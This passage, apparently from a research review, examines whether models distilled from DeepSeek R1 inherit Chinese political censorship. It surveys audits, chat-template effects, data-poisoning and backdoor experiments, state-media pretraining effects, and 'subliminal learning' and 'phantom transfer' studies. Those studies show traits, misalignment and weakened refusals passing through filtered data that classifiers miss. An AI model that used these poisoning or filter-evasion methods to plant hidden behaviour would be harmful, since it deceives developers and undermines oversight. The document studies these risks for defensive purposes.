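Cyberey and Evans also showed that the 7B student has information it leaves out of its answers. After the marker that opens the reasoning, the student normally writes either one line break, which leads into reasoning, or two, which end it immediately. The researchers scored each prompt from −1 to 1 using the difference between the probabilities of these two tokens. They compared the student's internal activity on high-scoring and low-scoring prompts to find a direction associated with skipping the reasoning, then shifted the activity in the opposite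 direction as the student wrote.

With this push, the student reasoned again and explained why Tiananmen is taboo in China. On Taiwan, a moderate push made it acknowledge that the matter is complex, and a stronger one made it call Taiwan an independent nation. The Tiananmen answer shows that the student had the facts. The Taiwan answers are harder to interpret, because the stronger push may have changed the student's position as well as how readily it answered.

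### Why the audits disagree

Random variation between runs cannot explain the difference between 0.3 percent and 44 percent. Naseh et al. and Cyberey and Evans both sampled at a temperature of 0.6 (a setting that controls how randomly each token is chosen), and each used more than a thousand prompts.

Audit results depend on how censorship is defined, as they did when Qiu and colleagues audited R1. Under the classification prompt in *R1dacted*, partial answers and factual errors count as uncensored, so a student that reasoned at length and then left out the main point would too. But both that prompt and Cyberey and Evans count explicit refusals, so a stricter definition cannot explain why refusals went from almost none to between a quarter and almost half.

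The choice of prompts explains some of the gap. Naseh and colleagues filtered out harmful prompts, whereas Cyberey and Evans used prompts from two existing collections without such a filter. The first collection appears to be a version of one that Naseh and colleagues rejected because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused most of it. The second consists of prompts selected because Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct refused them, which would favor high refusal rates in other Qwen models. The refusal rates alone are therefore weak evidence of political censorship.

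The empty reasoning is better evidence because the students rarely skipped their reasoning on the harmful prompts, as they should have if they were only reacting to dangerous requests. Many of the sensitive prompts were also ordinary questions. The one about an invasion of Taiwan would fit in the *R1dacted* list.

Language could partly explain why *R1dacted* and the topic search conflict. Naseh and colleagues tested the students only in English, whereas the topic search used Chinese requests for any term containing Chinese characters, as most of the student's terms did. R1 itself censored more in Chinese than in Korean or Farsi. But the prompts Cyberey and Evans print are in English, so language cannot explain the hundredfold gap in the table. None of the three groups compared a student's answers to the same questions in two languages.

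The most likely cause of that gap is the chat template, the fixed text that software puts around a user's message before the model sees it. Cyberey and Evans used a template that ended with the marker that opens the reasoning. The student could then write one line break and reason, or two and skip the reasoning. Because its models sometimes skip their reasoning, DeepSeek recommends ending the template with the marker and one line break, which makes the model much more likely to reason. Naseh and colleagues do not state which template they used. If their software followed DeepSeek's recommendation, it would have suppressed the behavior they were trying to count.

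Their results fit this explanation. Almost all the students' censored answers had some text in the reasoning, as expected if the template had prevented the students from skipping it. When Naseh and colleagues forced R1 to reason, 215 answers were still censored. In 202 of them, R1 reasoned first and then refused or gave a stock answer, the same unusual form they found in the students.

This is still an inference. The R1 experiment shows that forcing the teacher to reason removes most of its censorship, and Cyberey and Evans's experiment shows that pushing a student toward reasoning can do the same in individual examples. Nobody appears to have tested the same student on the same prompts with and without the extra line break. That test would need little compute, since the smallest student has only 1.5 billion parameters, and both sets of prompts already exist.

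Rager and colleagues tested the opposite intervention on the Llama-based 70B student. They gave it 100 everyday questions with the reasoning already closed, and it refused only three. Empty reasoning is therefore not enough to cause refusals, and the topic must matter too. In a sample of 300 of this student's answers, half of them refusals, 96 percent of the refusals had empty reasoning, but only 60 percent of the answers with empty reasoning were refusals. The other 40 percent were brief replies to harmless questions or longer answers that matched official Chinese positions.

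Rager and colleagues also compared the raw scores the student gave to "Sorry" and "Okay" as the first word of its answer to the everyday questions. The gap between the scores was about 3.4 times as large after empty reasoning as after normal reasoning. They take this as evidence that empty reasoning pushes the student toward refusing. That follows only if "Sorry" scored higher than "Okay" in both conditions, which isn't obvious for questions the student normally answers.

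If the template explanation is right, an auditor can miss heavy censorship that a student shows under slightly different conditions. A developer who tests the student with DeepSeek's recommended settings and then deploys it with a different template could bring the censorship back without changing any weights.

### What the base model contributes

High censorship rates in the Qwen-based students may come from Alibaba's original Qwen models rather than from DeepSeek's data. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, put 300 politically sensitive questions to 25 open-weight models in Chinese. The 14B version of Qwen2.5 refused or hedged on 63 percent of them, and the 32B version did so on 45 percent. DeepSeek built two of its students on Qwen2.5 models of these sizes.

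There is some evidence against this. Naseh and colleagues also ran their prompts locally on QwQ-32B, Alibaba's own reasoning model, and saw only 13 clear refusals, mostly about Tiananmen. QwQ was much more censored on Alibaba's website, presumably because of an external filter. But the local result does not rule out censorship in the Qwen family, because the prompts were ones that R1 censored, not ones that Qwen did, and a template that forced the students to reason may also have forced QwQ to reason.

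The form of the censorship is better evidence of its source than the rate. Qwen2.5 models do not normally write a separate reasoning section, so the habit of leaving one empty must have come from DeepSeek's data. In one example that Cyberey and Evans print, the 7B student also answered a question about early Covid cases with R1's standard refusal, word for word. So DeepSeek's data probably supplied the style of the refusals, but results from the Qwen-based students can't show whether a model without Alibaba's earlier training would have refused the same questions.

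A Llama-based student is a better test of whether distillation passes on censorship. Meta had no legal reason to train Llama to protect the Chinese government from criticism. Llama's pretraining data may have included a good deal of official Chinese text, but the base model that Rager and colleagues used for comparison was trained on the same data and did not refuse the China-specific categories. The 70B student differs from that base model only in its training on DeepSeek's 800,000 samples, so if the student refuses questions that the base model answers, those samples must be responsible.

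The wording of the refusals also supports this. Rager and colleagues report that the 70B student typically refuses with an empty reasoning section followed by "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question". R1's refusal therefore appears in students built on base models from two unrelated companies. Llama is very unlikely to have produced that exact sentence without seeing it in training.

Nobody has published a test in which the 70B student and Llama-3.3-70B answer the same political questions under a template that lets the student skip its reasoning, so it is unknown how much censorship the distillation added. Rager and colleagues point out that their method cannot show whether developers trained a refusal on purpose or the model generalized it from other data. A few dozen censored samples might have been enough to teach a broader habit of censorship, and they could have come from the reused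 V3 data rather than from R1's answers.

### Derivative models outside China

Ito and Takaguchi were mainly interested in Japanese companies that retrain Chinese models for their home market. They found 19 such models from six companies, released between December 2023 and July 2025, with about 133,500 downloads in total. Most build on Qwen. A few start from DeepSeek's Qwen-based students, so they could inherit behavior from both Alibaba's training and DeepSeek's data.

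These derivative models show which habits survive from a base model, but they don't directly show what a student learns from a teacher's answers. They are still relevant to a student built on Qwen, which could inherit habits from its base model as well as from its teacher.

The 300 questions came from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University published in 2024 to help developers meet China's safety requirements. Ito and Takaguchi limited each answer to 100 tokens and searched it for phrases such as "cannot answer" and "as an AI language model". They tested 25 models, including four Japanese derivatives of Qwen that they did not name.

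| Group | Models | Average rate of refusing or hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 17 | 40.7% |
| Japanese derivatives of Qwen | 4 | 11.7% |
| Western (all Llama) | 4 | 5.8% |

The derivatives' scores varied widely. Two scored zero, one scored 11 percent, and one scored 35.7 percent, close to the Chinese average. All four had further pretraining on Japanese text, so this alone does not explain why some lost the behavior and others kept it. The difference may come from the fine-tuning that usually follows, which the companies rarely disclose.

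The questions are a poor test of political censorship in particular. One is how to use false information and inflammatory rhetoric to build support for the Uyghur independence movement, and a cautious model from any country might refuse to answer it. Llama 2 13B refused 21 percent of the set, so the 11 percent score is weak evidence by itself.

The answers are stronger evidence of inherited censorship than the scores. One derivative generated the claim that Taiwan is an inseparable part of China and that the Chinese government firmly opposes separatism. The Uyghur independence movement was described in the output of another as "illegal, violent and destructive". A Japanese company would have no obvious reason to teach a model either line. The keyword search would have missed both answers, so the counts probably understate how much official language the derivatives retained.

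For the same reason, a score of zero does not prove that a model is free of censorship. Baichuan 7B, an entirely Chinese model, also scored zero. But Ito and Takaguchi read individual answers too, and they report that the political traits had diminished considerably in the two derivatives that scored zero.

They also note that a program run by Japan's economy ministry and its research agency had registered some of the 19 models as "domestic base models". A buyer who relied on that label would have little reason to check the model's answers on Taiwan.

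Several better-known products also reuse Chinese weights, including Rakuten AI 3.0 from the Japanese online retailer, Composer 2 from the American maker of the Cursor code editor, and one version of SEA-LION, a Singaporean family of models for Southeast Asian languages. All three are derivative models, not distilled students. There seem to be no published tests of their political answers. Such tests could be relevant even for Composer 2, which writes software, because the documents and websites it works on can contain political text.

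### Identifying an undisclosed teacher

DeepSeek disclosed where its students came from. Other developers may not, especially if the teacher's terms of use forbid distillation, and an auditor who doesn't know the teacher cannot test for that teacher's particular behaviors. A model built from another model's weights is easier to trace because an auditor with both sets of weights can compare them directly. A student need not share any weights with its teacher, so the evidence has to come from the text it generates.

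In 2026, researchers found it very hard to identify the teacher from the student alone, because any two good models will assign high probability to many of the same sentences, whether or not one learned from the other. The task becomes manageable if the auditor also has the student's predecessor, an earlier model from the same developer's line. The auditor collects answers from several candidate teachers and measures how closely the student matches each set, compared with its predecessor. If the student matches R1's answers much better than its predecessor did, but GPT-4o's only slightly better, R1 is the more likely teacher. The comparison removes similarity that existed before the suspected distillation.

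The auditor usually doesn't know which prompts the developer used, so the method reconstructs plausible prompt templates from the model's output. In controlled experiments with a single teacher, it identified the teacher almost every time, even when most of the training procedure was hidden. It also tests statistically whether any distillation took place, and it can handle cases where the true teacher may not be among the candidates.

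Results for commercial models are less certain. Developers have trained on one another's output for years, directly or through web pages, so auditors often have no known right answer to check the method against. The researchers report new evidence of possible distillation involving QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, but it does not prove a link. The near-perfect accuracy applies to students with one teacher, while a developer may well combine answers from several. A company's first model also has no predecessor, although the public base model it started from might serve as a substitute if the auditor can identify it.

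Finding the teacher would help an auditor choose which stock phrases to look for and which template to try. It would not show that the student had inherited the teacher's censorship, as the dispute over DeepSeek's own students makes clear.

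## Experiments with censored or state-written text in the training data

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many censored answers, if any, were in the 800,000 samples used to train its six student models, so audits of those models cannot show how many it takes to make a student censor. Naseh and colleagues trained their own student and added a known number of R1's censored answers to its training data.

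### Thirty answers about Taiwan

The researchers trained copies of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter model, on seven versions of a published set of 1,000 reasoning examples. To each version they added 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 30 of R1's answers about Taiwan, chosen at random from its censored answers. All the added answers were official templates with empty reasoning. After five passes over the data, they asked each model 200 other questions about Taiwan and had GPT-4.1 judge whether the replies were censored.

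With 30 added answers, the student censored 191 of the 200 questions, or 95.5 percent. With ten, it censored 82 percent.

Naseh and colleagues also varied which ten answers they added. When they used one clearly worded question from each of ten subtopics, the rate was 84.5 percent, only five more questions than with the random ten. The wording of the answers mattered more. When they replaced all ten answers with the refusal R1 gives when asked about Tiananmen Square, the rate rose to 98.5 percent.

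They suggest that a single repeated sentence is easier to memorize. The scoring may also have contributed, because GPT-4.1 counted partial answers as uncensored. A student could therefore pass by mixing official phrases with some real information, but not by giving a bare refusal. Either way, R1's refusals may do more damage per example than its templates, even though they make up under 3 percent of its censored answers. That would fit the audits, in which DeepSeek's own students repeated this refusal word for word.

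### Effects beyond Taiwan

As the researchers added more Taiwan answers, censorship also rose on 200 questions from ten other sensitive categories, though it stayed below the Taiwan rate. The student had apparently learned a broader habit, perhaps to answer questions about Chinese politics with an official paragraph. A developer who finds censored answers on one topic in a data set should test the student on other topics too.

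The third test used biology, chemistry and physics questions from OpenThoughts, a public collection of reasoning problems. The more censored answers the training data contained, the more often the student answered these questions without any visible reasoning. This behavior had spread from political questions to science, though the answers were not necessarily wrong. Cyberey and Evans saw little of this in DeepSeek's students, which skipped their reasoning on no more than about 3 percent of harmless prompts. The many reasoning problems in DeepSeek's data may have kept the behavior from spreading.

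The researchers also ran three standard benchmarks. AIME 2024 has competition mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and MATH-500 covers a wider range of mathematics. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct before training | 16.7% | 33.8% | 77.0% |
| Trained, no censored answers | 16.7% | 41.9% | 84.6% |
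| Trained, 1 censored answer | 10.0% | 41.9% | 81.0% |
| Trained, 10 censored answers | 20.0% | 44.9% | 81.0% |
| Trained, 30 censored answers | 20.0% | 43.4% | 81.2% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the differences in that column amount to three problems at most. On MATH-500, every model trained with censored answers scored about 2 to 5 points below the model trained without them. But the drop was as large with one censored answer as with thirty, so the more likely explanation is that the clean model scored high by chance.

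A developer who distilled this data for its mathematics would have been satisfied, because the student with 30 censored answers in its training data beats its base model on all three benchmarks. None of the benchmarks includes questions about Chinese politics, and a score based on final answers doesn't measure missing reasoning. Counting the empty reasoning sections in the same benchmark runs would take almost no extra work and might give the first sign of a problem.

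The experiment covers one topic and one small student model. Taiwan may be an unusually easy topic to learn, because official statements about it repeat a few fixed phrases. The test questions also came from the same collection as the added questions, so the two sets were probably similar in style.

The choice of base model is a bigger problem. Ito and Takaguchi found that larger Qwen2.5 models refused or hedged on about half of their political questions, so the 7B model may already have had a tendency that ten examples were enough to strengthen. Censorship rose as more answers were added, which shows that they had an effect, but the same answers might have less effect on a model without Alibaba's earlier training. Repeating the experiment with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B would test this cheaply.

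Even Llama might not be a perfectly neutral base. The *Fortune* article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’...* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes tests by Meta's Oversight Board in which the newer Llama 4 Maverick wrote every requested protest flyer against Donald Trump and King Charles but refused all five against Xi Jinping. In one refusal, it wrote that such criticism could be illegal in China. Repeating the experiment with Llama would therefore require testing the base model before training as well.

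### Does the count or the share matter?

Naseh and colleagues kept the number of clean examples at 1,000 while varying the number of censored answers. Ten censored answers made up about 1 percent of the data, and thirty made up about 3 percent. Because the count and share of censored answers rose together, the results are consistent with either one mattering.

The two possibilities lead to very different estimates for larger data sets. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, lists two smaller sets that other developers distilled from R1. The table shows how many censored answers each set would need to reach the shares in the Taiwan experiment. If only the count matters, ten or thirty censored answers would be enough in every row.

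| Data set | Samples | Needed for the 1% share | Needed for the 3% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke Labs | 17,000 | about 170 | about 500 |
| Light-R1 | 79,000 | about 780 | about 2,300 |
| DeepSeek's six students | 804,745 | about 8,000 | about 23,400 |

The best evidence that the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the training text comes from research on backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, planting documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter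 model's training text.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to distillation. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Whether the trigger worked depended mainly on the number of planted samples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference. If censorship behaves the same way, a few dozen censored answers from R1 could affect a student model trained on 800,000 samples.

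Censorship may behave differently from a backdoor. A backdoor trigger is usually a phrase that appears nowhere else in the data, so no clean examples counteract the planted ones. Taiwan, however, can come up in ordinary answers about chip factories or typhoons, and a student model trained on many of these also learns to answer normally. In a data set of only mathematics and code, the word "Taiwan" might work almost like a trigger. For DeepSeek's student models, the result would depend largely on whether the "general" samples discuss Taiwan frankly.

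Repetition also matters. The student in the Taiwan experiment was trained on each censored answer five times, whereas DeepSeek made only two or three passes over its data. Thirty such answers would give 150 exposures in the Taiwan experiment and 60 to 90 in DeepSeek's training.

Clean data can even make planted examples more effective. The simplest demonstration in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The researchers added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them all as 7. The network learned to call patched digits from 0 to 4 a 7 almost every time, with or without clean images of those digits in the training data. Without the clean images, it misread patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which the researchers had never mislabeled, only 9.8 percent of the time. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled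 images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised that figure to 60.5 percent.

Their explanation is that the mislabeled images alone do not show whether the patch or the digit determines the label. The clean images rule out the digit, so the network relies on the patch wherever it appears. If language models learn censorship similarly, the amount of clean data might have little effect on questions about Taiwan but greatly affect how far the censorship spreads to other topics.

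The clean data has to resemble the planted examples to have this effect. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating at tasks, all of which carried a special system prompt. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7 percent of the time. Mixing in honest answers to the same kind of task raised the rate to 15.7 percent, but mixing in math word problems left it about the same, at 6.0 percent. So the short general answers in DeepSeek's data would probably matter more than the 600,000 reasoning problems.

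In other cases, dilution weakens the effect. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which a backdoor in human preference data failed when it made up less than about 5 percent of the data. In one of their own experiments, the effect declined once a batch, the group of samples used for a single training step, contained fewer than one planted example on average. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the six students trained in batches of 64, so fewer than about 12,600 censored answers would average less than one per batch. But the 250 documents that worked for Souly and colleagues were a far smaller share of their data, so this limit evidently doesn't hold everywhere.

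As a first guess, whether a student learns to censor a topic depends more on the number of censored answers about it in the training data than on their share. The fine-tuning results support this over a hundredfold range of clean data, but it is only a guess for DeepSeek's students. If thirty censored answers are enough, the students' very low censorship rates in *R1dacted* suggest that their 800,000 training samples contained almost none, unless the chat template hid the behavior. If the share matters, the samples could have included thousands of censored answers with little effect. Training students on 30 censored answers mixed with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 clean ones would help settle this, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

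### Official text in pretraining data

A model can also learn from official text that was not written to answer a question. Amed and Knockel (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM*, warned that training on state-censored text makes a model's output more likely to align with the state. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies that trace the influence of official text from public web data to commercial models.

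The researchers first searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text with 189.5 million Chinese-language documents. They compared these documents with news articles scripted by China's Publicity Department and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an official study app of the Communist Party. Their page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* describes the matching method. They split every document into overlapping five-word sequences and used these to score its similarity to the official articles from 0 to 1. They counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match.

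About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent, roughly 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents with keywords about the party's plenums, the rate reached 24 percent. The threshold of 0.2 allows for partial overlap, so a page that quotes an official speech at length to criticize it could also count. Still, the search suggests that much of the Chinese-language training text about the country's leadership repeats official wording.

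Blocking government websites would not remove all of this text. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, the paper's corresponding author, describes how official phrasing recirculates through newspapers, apps and reposts until it looks like ordinary web text.

Companies do not disclose their training data, so the second study tested whether commercial models had memorized distinctive official phrases. The researchers gave the models the first half of each phrase and checked whether they completed it. According to Osmonbekov, Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and three OpenAI models did so between 3 and nearly 10 percent of the time. Waight and colleagues report that this matches or exceeds the rate for general web text. The models had probably seen the phrases in training, but the test is weak evidence of how many official documents were in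 their data, since a phrase that appears on thousands of pages is easy to memorize.

### Further training of Llama 2

Waight and colleagues tested whether training on Chinese state media changes a model's answers by continuing the pretraining of Meta's Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little of it. They trained separate versions on scripted news, on other state-controlled news and on general Chinese text from CulturaX. They asked the models about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics, and compared each answer with one from an instruction-tuned Llama 2 model without the extra pretraining. If the extra text had no effect, each version would give the more favorable answer about half the time.

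*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* shows that training on scripted news, other state media, or general Chinese text made a model's answers more favorable to the government. Scripted news had the largest effect and general text the smallest. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more pro-government answer in nearly 80 percent of comparisons when the questions were in Chinese. Because the general text, used as a control, also had an effect, some of the shift would have happened without any selection of official articles. However, the general text contains some official writing too, so the control does not fully separate the effect of propaganda from that of training on more Chinese text.

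Training on more scripted articles changed the substance of some answers. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the baseline model answered that it was. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model called China democratic and referred to the party's idea of "people's democracy". The training also affected answers in other languages, most of all those with writing systems similar to that of Chinese, such as Japanese.

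These 6,400 articles made up all of the additional training data up to that point. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the same number would do when mixed into hundreds of millions of other documents, or whether the effect at that scale would depend on the number of articles or their share of the data.

Later training can also remove some of the effect. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on data in which between 0.001 and 0.1 percent of the text favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. This text shifted the models' preferences. After instruction tuning on clean data, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the shift, but one with 709 million kept under 15 percent. It is unknown whether models the size of Llama 2 13B would keep even less.

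The remaining studies looked for the same pattern in commercial models. Nine annotators compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favorable to the Chinese government 75.3 percent of the time, while answers to questions unrelated to China showed no meaningful difference. Across 37 countries, models' answers in the local language were more pro-government, relative to their answers in English, in countries with less press freedom. These comparisons are correlational. Hendrix (2026) writes in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* that the researchers suspect a by-product of training rather than a direct attempt at manipulation.

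Avoiding Chinese teacher models therefore does not remove the risk. If an American teacher model generates the training answers in Chinese, the student model could become more favorable to the Chinese government than if the same teacher generated them in English.

### A few answers compared with a mass of text

Training on 30 censored answers produced a 95.5 percent censorship rate, while training on 6,400 official articles produced a more favorable answer than the baseline's in about 80 percent of comparisons. These percentages measure different things, so they don't show that a censored answer has hundreds of times the effect of an article. The 95.5 percent counts replies that refuse or avoid the question. The 80 percent counts replies that are even slightly more favorable than the baseline's, and 50 percent would mean no difference.

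Each of R1's censored answers follows a user's question, so a student trained on them learns a way of replying. News articles contain no such exchange, but training on them makes certain claims and phrases more likely, and the model may then use these in an otherwise normal answer. A test for refusals or empty reasoning could miss this effect.

A developer distilling from R1 can search even 800,000 question-and-answer pairs for Chinese political topics and delete the suspicious ones. But if the student's base model learned official claims in pretraining, the developer cannot remove the documents that taught them, because someone else has already trained that model. Having another model rewrite the text before pretraining would not reliably remove such claims either. In a test by Graf and colleagues, about two-thirds of the planted claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived such rewriting,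 while cruder attacks based on unnatural strings of text did not.

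## Experiments with no political text in the training data

Training on thirty censored answers made a student model censor nearly every question about Taiwan, so a careful developer would delete everything about Chinese politics before training. Researchers disagree about whether this is enough to keep the student from inheriting censorship. In July 2026 the San Francisco company CTGT reported that an American model had learned finance from a DeepSeek model without picking up its censorship. The same month, an independent researcher trained another American model on a Qwen model's answers to 20,000 general prompts, only four of which a filter flagged as sensitive in China. After training, the student denied about 35 percent of the documented facts in a test on Chinese politics, up from about 1 percent before.

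Without a discovery from 2025, few people would have expected finance problems or general questions to transmit censorship at all.

### Owls in number sequences

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They threw out any sequence that broke a strict format, then fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the rest. This copy named owls as its favorite animal much more often than before, and more often than a control copy trained on numbers the model wrote without the instruction.

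The researchers call it subliminal learning when a student model picks up a teacher's trait from training data with no visible connection to it. The effect also occurred with preferences for other animals and for trees, and when computer code or math reasoning replaced the numbers. In a more worrying version, the teacher was a misaligned model. The researchers kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and contained nothing misaligned, but the student still became misaligned. Neither AI classifiers nor the researchers' own reading reliably detected the traits in the data.

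If R1's censorship spread this way, its algebra solutions could carry it, and deleting political questions would not stop it. But the effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same model. Training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano changed a student built on GPT-4.1 nano but had no such effect on one built on Qwen2.5. The one exception was between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which Cloud and colleagues think were both developed from the same partly trained model.

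They also proved a theorem that explains the condition. In a simplified version, both models start from the same weights, and the teacher gets its trait from a small change d to those weights. On any input, the two models' outputs then differ by about Jd, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first small step is a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The part of this step that points along d is proportional to dᵀJᵀJd, the squared length of Jd, which can't be negative. So training on any input where d changes the output even slightly, including a list of numbers, moves the student toward the teacher.

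When the student starts from different weights from the teacher, the two models' outputs differ for many reasons unrelated to the trait, and the student has a different J, so the step is not guaranteed to point toward the teacher. Even with the same starting weights, the theorem covers only one very small step and does not predict how strong the trait will be after a full training run.

A later paper, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), traces the effect in two open models to a single steering vector, a fixed pattern added to the model's internal activity. The teacher's instruction to love owls has nearly the same effect as adding such a vector, and the student learns to reproduce the vector.

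The effect may also depend on the training method. Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety*, a vendor's summary of this research, describes a 2026 paper in which subliminal learning appeared with LoRA and disappeared with full fine-tuning. LoRA saves computing resources by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of added ones. Many developers use LoRA, so it would be only mildly reassuring if the effect were limited to that method.

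Subliminal learning in this original sense is not much of a worry for a developer who distills DeepSeek's answers into Llama. It is more relevant to someone who trains a Qwen model on answers from another version of that model.

### Teachers with altered refusals

*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (Konig, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) found that refusal behavior, which is closer to censorship than a liking for owls is, can spread in a similar way. Earlier research had shown that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in their internal activity. Konig and colleagues pushed two teachers, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, away from that direction by varying amounts, so that they complied with more harmful requests. Each teacher then answered harmless prompts drawn from a pool of 1,000, and the researchers trained a student,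 an unaltered copy of the same model, on the answers. They then gave teachers and students 100 harmful requests. The table shows how many of these requests led to answers that GPT-4.1 judged unsafe.

| Strength of the push | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
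| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

To compare the two families, the researchers divide the student's increase by the teacher's. At the strongest push, this ratio is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 0.61, for Qwen and 0.32 for Llama. The Llama figure is doubtful because 19 percent of that teacher's outputs were degenerate at this setting. At a push of 0.20, where only 1 percent were degenerate, Llama's ratio was 0.25. The Qwen student changed along with its teacher, but the Llama student barely changed until its teacher had lost nearly all its refusals.

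These students lost refusals, whereas inheriting censorship means gaining them, and only on certain topics. The experiment also lacks a control with the teacher pushed in a random direction, so some of the effect could come from training on the output of any disturbed model. Still, it is decent evidence that training on harmless answers can change what a student refuses when teacher and student are the same model.

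### Phantom transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) claim that traits can also cross from one model family to another. They replaced the number sequences with ordinary text. They told Google's Gemma-3-12B to be concise and to write with a positive feeling toward a target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom), then had it answer prompts from Alpaca, the set of everyday instructions that Casademunt and colleagues also used.

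The researchers then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns for the target. They told GPT-5.1-mini exactly how the attack worked, had it rate each remaining answer three times, and discarded any answer that received even one rating above zero. The remaining answers looked like a data set for teaching brevity.

Students from other model families still picked up the preference, measured by how often they named the target when asked for their favorite leader, religion and so on. After training on 20,000 of Gemma's answers, Llama-3.1-8B named Reagan 74 percent of the time and Qwen3-14B 96 percent. For Catholicism, the rates were 40 and 12 percent. Students trained on answers Gemma wrote without the hidden instruction never named either target.

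No further filter in the main tests flagged more than 6 percent of the remaining data. Having another model paraphrase every answer had more effect than filtering, as the next table shows. The "before" figures come from training on the data with a random tenth removed.

| Target | GPT-4.1, before | GPT-4.1, after paraphrasing | GPT-4.1 mini, before | GPT-4.1 mini, after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
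| Catholicism | 64% | 44% | 66% | 32% |
| Reagan | 80% | 60% | 78% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 8% | 59% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 44% | 36% | 52% |

For GPT-4.1 mini, three of the four rates fell by half or more, so Draganov and colleagues seem to understate that model's reductions when they call them marginal. Some of the signal probably depends on the exact wording, and the rest remains when the wording changes.

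That raises doubt about whether the signal is really hidden. Two of the pro-British answers that passed the original filters offer sympathy with "Oh, love, how dreadful" and recommend bin liners for a party. A later, stricter filter removed them. In an early version of the experiment, a teacher model with a hidden love of Catholicism compared homework to a crown of thorns. Other researchers suspect that the filters also miss looser associations, such as London with rain or fish and chips.

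The students' mistakes fit this suspicion. In that early version, some students trained on the pro-Catholic data preferred Eastern Orthodoxy, and some trained on the pro-Stalin data preferred Lenin. Text with a vaguely Soviet flavor might produce a preference for Lenin, but a secret code for "Stalin" probably would not. Draganov and colleagues similarly suggest that models from different families learn the same associations in pretraining. If so, phantom transfer is ordinary learning from hints too faint for the filters to catch. Whether this is right affects which data are dangerous, though it makes no difference to a developer whose filter fails.

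The attack worked better with more open-ended prompts, whose answers leave more room for faint hints. After training on 5,000 answers to the most open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, the student named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20 percent of the time for 5,000 answers to moderately open-ended prompts. The share of poisoned answers also mattered more than their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found that the number mattered more for trigger phrases, so the amount of data that is safe should probably be estimated separately for the two kinds of attack.

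Steering vectors explain phantom transfer less well than they explain the owl experiments. When the researchers generated the answers with a steering vector instead of an instruction and did not filter them, the students in most settings named the target or something close to it less than 20 percent of the time. The researchers find this confusing because many of those answers openly praised the target.

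The researchers also built a version with a trigger, in which mentioning Reagan made the student favor Catholicism. Direct questions about favorite things exposed the version without a trigger every time, but they also raised suspicion about a clean model in 30 percent of cases. The questions were much less effective on the version with the trigger.

The main limitation in applying phantom transfer to inherited censorship is that the researchers instructed the teacher, Gemma, to write every answer with a positive feeling toward its target. A Qwen model that suggests games for a children's party has no such instruction, and its political training may not affect the answer. Phantom transfer makes accidental transfer between model families plausible, but showing that it happens requires an experiment with a censored teacher.

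### Finance lessons from DeepSeek

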